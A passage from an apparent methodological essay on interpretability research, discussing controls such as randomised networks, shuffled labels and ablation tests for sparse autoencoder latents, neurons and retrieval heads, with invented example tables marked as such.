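The average explanation score also didn't distinguish poor SAEs from better ones. Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs on Pythia-1B with twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions and four active per token. The SAEs in their main experiments had 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active per token. The smaller SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their explanation scores were similar.

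Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average explanation score isn't enough to show that latents reflect learned computation. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The first version of their paper went further and suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The narrower conclusion fits their evidence better, because they did find differences between trained and random models.

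They also offer a partial explanation for how SAEs can work on random networks at all. Suppose a layer's input x is a sum of a few active features z along fixed directions D, plus noise ε. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The features in z are the same and just as sparse, but they have different directions, so an SAE can search for them after the random layer as well as before it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in experiments with small random networks, these steps seemed to preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure.

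Earlier studies had found larger gaps. Bricken and colleagues reported that latents were much less interpretable in a randomised one-layer language model, and Karvonen and colleagues found a larger gap in models of board games. The board-game result makes sense because the position of the pieces depends on the whole sequence of moves, which a latent tied to a single token can't capture. InterPLM's randomised control showed a similar split: latents for amino acid types remained, but matches to biological annotations disappeared. A randomised network is thus most informative for concepts that can't be read directly from single tokens.

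### What each comparison rules out

Randomising the weights is one of several possible controls. In an example with invented scores, the highest correlation between any neuron in a trained network and French text is 0.60, and a researcher repeats the search in four controls.

| Control | What it changes | Best score | What a clearly lower score rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which texts have the label "French" | 0.08 | Chance, including luck from a large search |
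| Rotated activations | Each neuron becomes a random mixture of its layer | 0.45 | A broad signal that most directions in the layer would pick up |
| Randomised weights | Everything the network learned | 0.30 | Structure that comes from the input and the architecture alone |
| Checkpoint from early in training | Everything the network learned later | 0.55 | Structure that the network had already learned by then |

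The first row shows only that the link isn't due to chance, provided the researcher shuffled whole documents rather than tokens. A random mixture of neurons does almost as well as the best neuron, so there is little reason to call the best one a French neuron. Training raised the share of variance the link explains from 9% to 36%, with most of the gain coming early.

Rotating activations is a useful control for claims about individual neurons but not for linear probes, because a probe can learn rotated weights and reach the same accuracy. An SAE trained on rotated activations should also perform largely the same, because it learns its own directions.

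The randomised weights also need specifying. In Heap and colleagues' larger models, random weights drawn at the trained model's scale gave SAE measurements closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did. They suggest that this is because weights change in size during training. A comparison with only the starting weights could therefore mistake an effect of scale for something the network learned. (The untrained networks in the neuron-matching study raise the same question.)

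Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE instead. They fix either the latents' directions or the weights that determine when latents are active at random values, and train the rest. In a looser version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, they report interpretability scores of 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

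But a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that stays within this limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues single out the looser version as matching full training on interpretability, so part of its success may come from real learning.

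In this study, an SAE seems able to get a high score without having learned its directions freely. The study can't show whether the concepts come from training the language model, because all three versions use a trained model.

Computing time also affects which control is practical. Shuffling labels or rotating a layer takes little computing, but every randomised network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor per SAE. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 randomised networks, which would take about 230 hours at that rate for a single layer. With only one randomised network, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, however much the trained network's result differs.

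### When a random network is the wrong comparison

One objection is that a random network still passes on a lot of information about its input, so a trained network can score no higher than a random one and still represent the concept. The latent for "papers" in the untrained Pythia does detect the word "papers", and this would not make a similar latent in the trained model any less accurate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point in its discussion of parts of speech. The layers that didn't beat the random networks still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is already in the token embeddings. The test measures how much the trained model adds to that. The paper asks researchers to report which control they used, since different controls test different things.

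This reply seems sufficient as long as the claim matches the control. Someone who wants a filter that detects French text needs to know how well a component works on new documents, even if a random network would do as well. But to claim that a model *learned* to represent French, they need to compare it with a network that has random weights. Many interpretability papers claim that a model learned something, often with only a shuffled-label test or a fixed cutoff as support.

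Beating a random network is also, in the paper's words, "a very low bar". A neuron that only tracks sentence length, like the false French neuron in the first section, could beat every randomised network. To rule out sentence length as the explanation, the researcher needs texts in which language and length vary independently.

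## Removal tests: whether components above the cutoff matter to the output

Knockoffs, shuffled labels and randomised networks can all strengthen the case that a link is real, but they don't show whether the trained network uses the component. To find out, a researcher has to change the component and see what happens to the output. The most common method is *ablation*, which removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero.

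### Tracking a concept and affecting the output

A neuron contributes its activation times its outgoing weights to the next layer, but its correlation with a concept depends only on its activation. A neuron can therefore have a correlation of 0.9 with French text but outgoing weights close to zero, so removing it changes almost nothing. Another neuron might have an activation of 5 on every input. It can't track any concept because it never varies, but setting it to zero could ruin the output because the later layers have adapted to its constant contribution.

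The result for the second neuron depends on the replacement value. Setting it to its mean, which is also 5, would have no effect at all. The average squared change in an activation is

setting to zero: variance + mean²

setting to the mean: variance

A removal test can set a component's activation to zero or to its mean. For an SAE latent with an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, the mean squared change in activation is 1.00 when it is set to zero and 0.99 when it is set to its mean, so the choice hardly matters. For a neuron with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the corresponding values are 26 and 1. Zero is five standard deviations from this neuron's mean, so the damage from setting it to zero may come from giving later layers a value they never received in training.

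A smaller change isn't always less harmful. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of units from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting them to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because units in these networks are often at zero, while no real image puts hundreds of them at their means at once. Replacing a component's activation with its activation on another input avoids values that the component never takes, but the new value can still form an unnatural combination with the other activations.

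Removal tests can miss components that matter if those components are redundant. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the next layer needs only one of them. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the signal. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that this redundancy can make tests of single units misleading.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) accounts for attention heads that compensate for each other by removing heads one after another. Each step measures how much additional damage removing a head does once the heads already chosen are gone. The search stops after ten heads or when a step adds less than 5% of the first step's effect. This can reveal a head whose loss another head had partly made up for. It can still miss two heads that fully substitute for each other, because removing either one alone does no damage, so the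 search may choose neither.

### Selective units and ski resorts

Morcos and colleagues tested directly whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (highest class average − average over other classes) / (highest class average + average over other classes)

A unit whose average activation is 6 for its favourite class and 2 for the others has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Researchers removed units one at a time and measured how selectivity correlated with the effect on the test loss, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several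 classes, predicted the effect of removal no better than selectivity did.

Part of the negative correlation could come from depth, since selectivity rose in later layers while removing units did more damage in early ones. Morcos and colleagues therefore examined each layer separately. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. A selectivity cutoff would not have helped find important units in early or later layers.

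Their measure of importance covers all classes at once, so it can hide a large effect on one of them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked at one class at a time. They studied the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They tested how well the network distinguished each kind from all the others, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

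| Units removed, of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network nearly lost its ability to recognise ski resorts, but its overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Overall accuracy can hide such a loss because even complete failure on one of 365 equally common scenes would directly lower it by at most 0.27 points. This objection is weaker for the two correlations that Morcos and colleagues report, because both datasets have only ten classes.

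The four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose them for their effect on ski-resort accuracy in the training images and looked up their Network Dissection labels afterwards. They measured the effects in the table on other images, so chance in the selection doesn't explain them. The experiment therefore shows that some important units have sensible labels, but not how many units with an IoU above 0.04 are important. Bau and colleagues also plot importance against IoU. Units that were important to more classes tended to have a higher IoU, but they give no correlation coefficient.

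Their experiment with an image generator does choose units by association. In a network that draws churches, they ranked 512 units by their IoU with the trees in its pictures. Removing the top 20 reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures and left buildings intact. A generator's units are computed before the picture, so an association is more likely to reflect an influence on the output than it is in a classifier. The main text doesn't report removing 20 random units for comparison, and the top 20 were chosen by rank, so the result can't support a cutoff of 0.04 in particular. The activation threshold was also the top 1% of locations instead of the top 0.5%, which makes an IoU of 0.04 at least four times the chance level instead of at least eight.

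Later work distinguished whether a trained network uses selective units from whether it needs to learn them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments that removed several units together and found a mild benefit from selectivity. It also describes networks that performed well even though their training discouraged selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters during the first epochs, an effect that a removal test on the finished network can't detect.

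### Translation neurons

Correlation between models has done better in removal tests. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 small networks on United Nations documents, most of them to translate English into one of five languages. (Anthony Bau led this study, and David Bau led Network Dissection.) In each network's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, they ranked the 500 top-layer neurons by each neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another network.

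Erasing the top 50 neurons of an English-Spanish network lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference translation, by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Erasing a random 50 as well would have shown whether the top neurons are unusually important or the bottom ones unusually unimportant. Zeroing the top neurons may also do more damage simply because their activations are larger, which correlation doesn't measure.

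Many of the top neurons track a word's position in the sentence. Position accounts for 92% of the variance in the first-ranked neuron. The fourth is harder to describe, because position accounts for only 11% and word identity for 6%. It may track something else, and a researcher who looked only for those two properties would have missed this neuron.

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) found that erasing neurons in order of how well they predicted parts of speech or word meanings hurt translation less than erasing them in order of how strongly they correlated with neurons in other models. The neurons that best predicted these properties were not the ones translation depended on most, at least by this measure.

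However, some neurons that track a grammatical property also affect it in the translation. Bau and colleagues found neurons that predicted the tense of the translated verb, then changed those neurons' activations. Changing a single neuron turned 67% of past-tense verbs into the present and 49% of present-tense verbs into the past. Success rates were lower for number (37%) and gender (21%), even with five neurons each. These tests are more informative than a drop in BLEU because the output has to change in a predicted way, which general damage to the network would rarely cause.

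### Swapping activations to test explanations

Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to OpenAI's neuron explanations. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have when the prompt says 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and counted how often a swap produced the predicted answer.

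Huang and colleagues swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons, choosing them by the score of an explanation that named the concept, by how closely their activations followed the concept, or at random. Each comparison used equal numbers of neurons. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations did about as well as choosing them at random. For explanations that named numbers, it did better than random, but far worse than choosing by activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed a concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. Swapping one neuron was not enough in any task.

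This is evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but it doesn't test the 0.8 cutoff. Fewer than 1% of the model's neurons pass that cutoff, so the larger groups must consist mostly of neurons below it.

The success of the activation-based ranking also warrants some caution because Huang and colleagues computed the ranking on the test inputs. In addition, swapping a neuron's activation between two inputs can only have an effect if the activation differs between them, which is more likely for neurons chosen because they respond to the concept and not to other words. A fairer control would be neurons whose activations change just as much between the inputs but don't follow the concept.

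### What was the control for universal neurons?

Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons in GPT2-small, those with an excess correlation above 0.5, matter more than the rest. They set neurons' outputs to zero and measured the rise in loss and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities shift. Removing all universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing "all non-universal neurons" changed them very little. They report the same pattern at cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6.

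Taken literally, the second result is surprising, because removing 94% of a language model's neurons should do severe damage even if each one matters little. At the last checkpoint, about 2,100 neurons are universal and about 34,800 aren't, so the control group is over 16 times as large. A smaller control sample could explain the result, but Nandan and colleagues describe no sampling, random groups or matching by size, and they show the effects only in graphs. Without the code or a replication, readers can't tell which comparison the graphs show.

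If the groups were equal in size, the finding would be plausible but still need further controls. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing one takes away more of the layer's output than removing a typical neuron. Layer matters too, since Nandan and colleagues found by far the largest effects for universal neurons in the first layer. A good control group would have as many neurons in each layer as the universal group, with similar weights and activation frequencies. The experiment as published can't establish that universality itself makes a neuron important.

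### Retrieval heads

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts from a long document into the answer. They hid a short passage, the needle, in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked about it. A head copies a token if its highest weight falls on the needle token that the model is about to produce. Its retrieval score is

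retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies ÷ all needle tokens

averaged over about 600 tests. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if it scores at least 0.1, and about 3% to 6% of heads do. (The caption of one graph says that fewer than 5% score above 0.5, which is a separate figure and not the cutoff.) They don't justify 0.1, though it is far above chance. A head that put its highest weight on a random token would score 0.001 at most.

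Wu and colleagues then removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing 50 of them, about 5% of all heads, brought every model below 50 on the needle test, while removing 50 random heads did much less damage. The models began to give incomplete answers once the heads scoring above 0.4 were removed, and they invented answers more often as weaker heads were removed too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads partly compensate for one another. The retrieval heads matter as a group, but the test doesn't show whether a head scoring 0.12 matters more than one scoring 0.08.

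Newer models give similar results. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that removing all 87 retrieval heads from OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, while removing 87 other heads at random had no effect. The paper calls this a double dissociation, but that would require a second task on which removing the random heads hurts performance and removing the retrieval heads doesn't. Because all 87 retrieval heads were removed at once, a dozen of them could be responsible for the whole drop.

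The copying score also misses important heads. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored heads by how much weight they give to the relevant documents while the model reads the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top 32 heads by this score almost eliminated needle retrieval. Removing the top 32 by the copying score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle task. Only eight heads were in both groups, compared with about one expected by chance. A head can help find a fact without copying it, so any cutoff on the copying score, however low, could exclude it.

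Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept the copying score but chose the cutoff separately for each model in pilot experiments, using 0.1 for Llama-3.1 and 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3. They trained each model to prefer its own answers to those of a copy without its retrieval heads. This raised Llama's score on long documents from 46.40 to 48.68. When the copy lacked an equal number of randomly chosen other heads, the score still rose to 47.19, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. For Qwen3 at the same document length, removing random heads worked slightly better than removing retrieval heads.

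Other recent studies use removal tests to choose the score itself. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compared several ways of scoring heads in models that read images, and found that attention during the answer identified more important heads than attention during the question. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) separates heads that attend to the right image from heads that pass on information about it. It takes the top 100 of each kind, then separately removes the heads in both lists and those in only one. It predicts that removing the 35 to 47 heads in both lists will have the greatest effect, even though this is the smallest group and removing fewer heads would tend to have less effect.

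Choosing heads by their contribution to the answer can make a removal test circular. If a head directly raises the probability of the right word, removing it will lower that probability whether or not the head retrieves anything. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) therefore compares the top-ranked heads with both random heads and heads whose equally large contributions come mainly from text outside the needle. Removing the top-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, while removing the heads that draw mainly on other text reduced it no more than removing random heads did.

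### Finding a cutoff for importance

Most of these tests compare the effect of removing the top-ranked components with that of removing the bottom-ranked or random ones. To justify a particular cutoff, a researcher needs to know how the effect of removal changes with the score, especially near the cutoff.

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) provides a good starting point for the controls. It removes a group of heads and compares the result with random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer:

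effect = average task score without the random heads − task score without the chosen heads

It uses examples that played no part in choosing the heads, and corrects for multiple tests. Its three random groups give a usable average but are too few to show reliably how much such groups vary. As with randomised networks, reaching a p-value of 0.05 from this comparison alone would require at least 19 random groups.

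One could repeat the same measurement for groups from different score ranges. In this invented example, each group has 20 heads. The figures show the accuracy lost in percentage points, with the average for matched random groups in brackets.

| Retrieval score | Group removed alone | Further loss after removing all higher-scoring heads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | 40 (2) | 40 (2) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 (2) | 30 (3) |
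| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 (2) | 11 (3) |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2 (2) | 3 (3) |

Removing only the heads between 0.1 and 0.2 does no more damage than removing random heads, which supports a cutoff of 0.2. Those heads do matter once the stronger heads are gone, which supports 0.1. A cutoff of 0.2 therefore suits a claim about which heads the intact model relies on, while 0.1 suits a claim about which heads can take over retrieval. If the damage had declined smoothly, with no clear drop to the random level, neither cutoff would mark a real boundary, and the researcher would need to report the whole curve.
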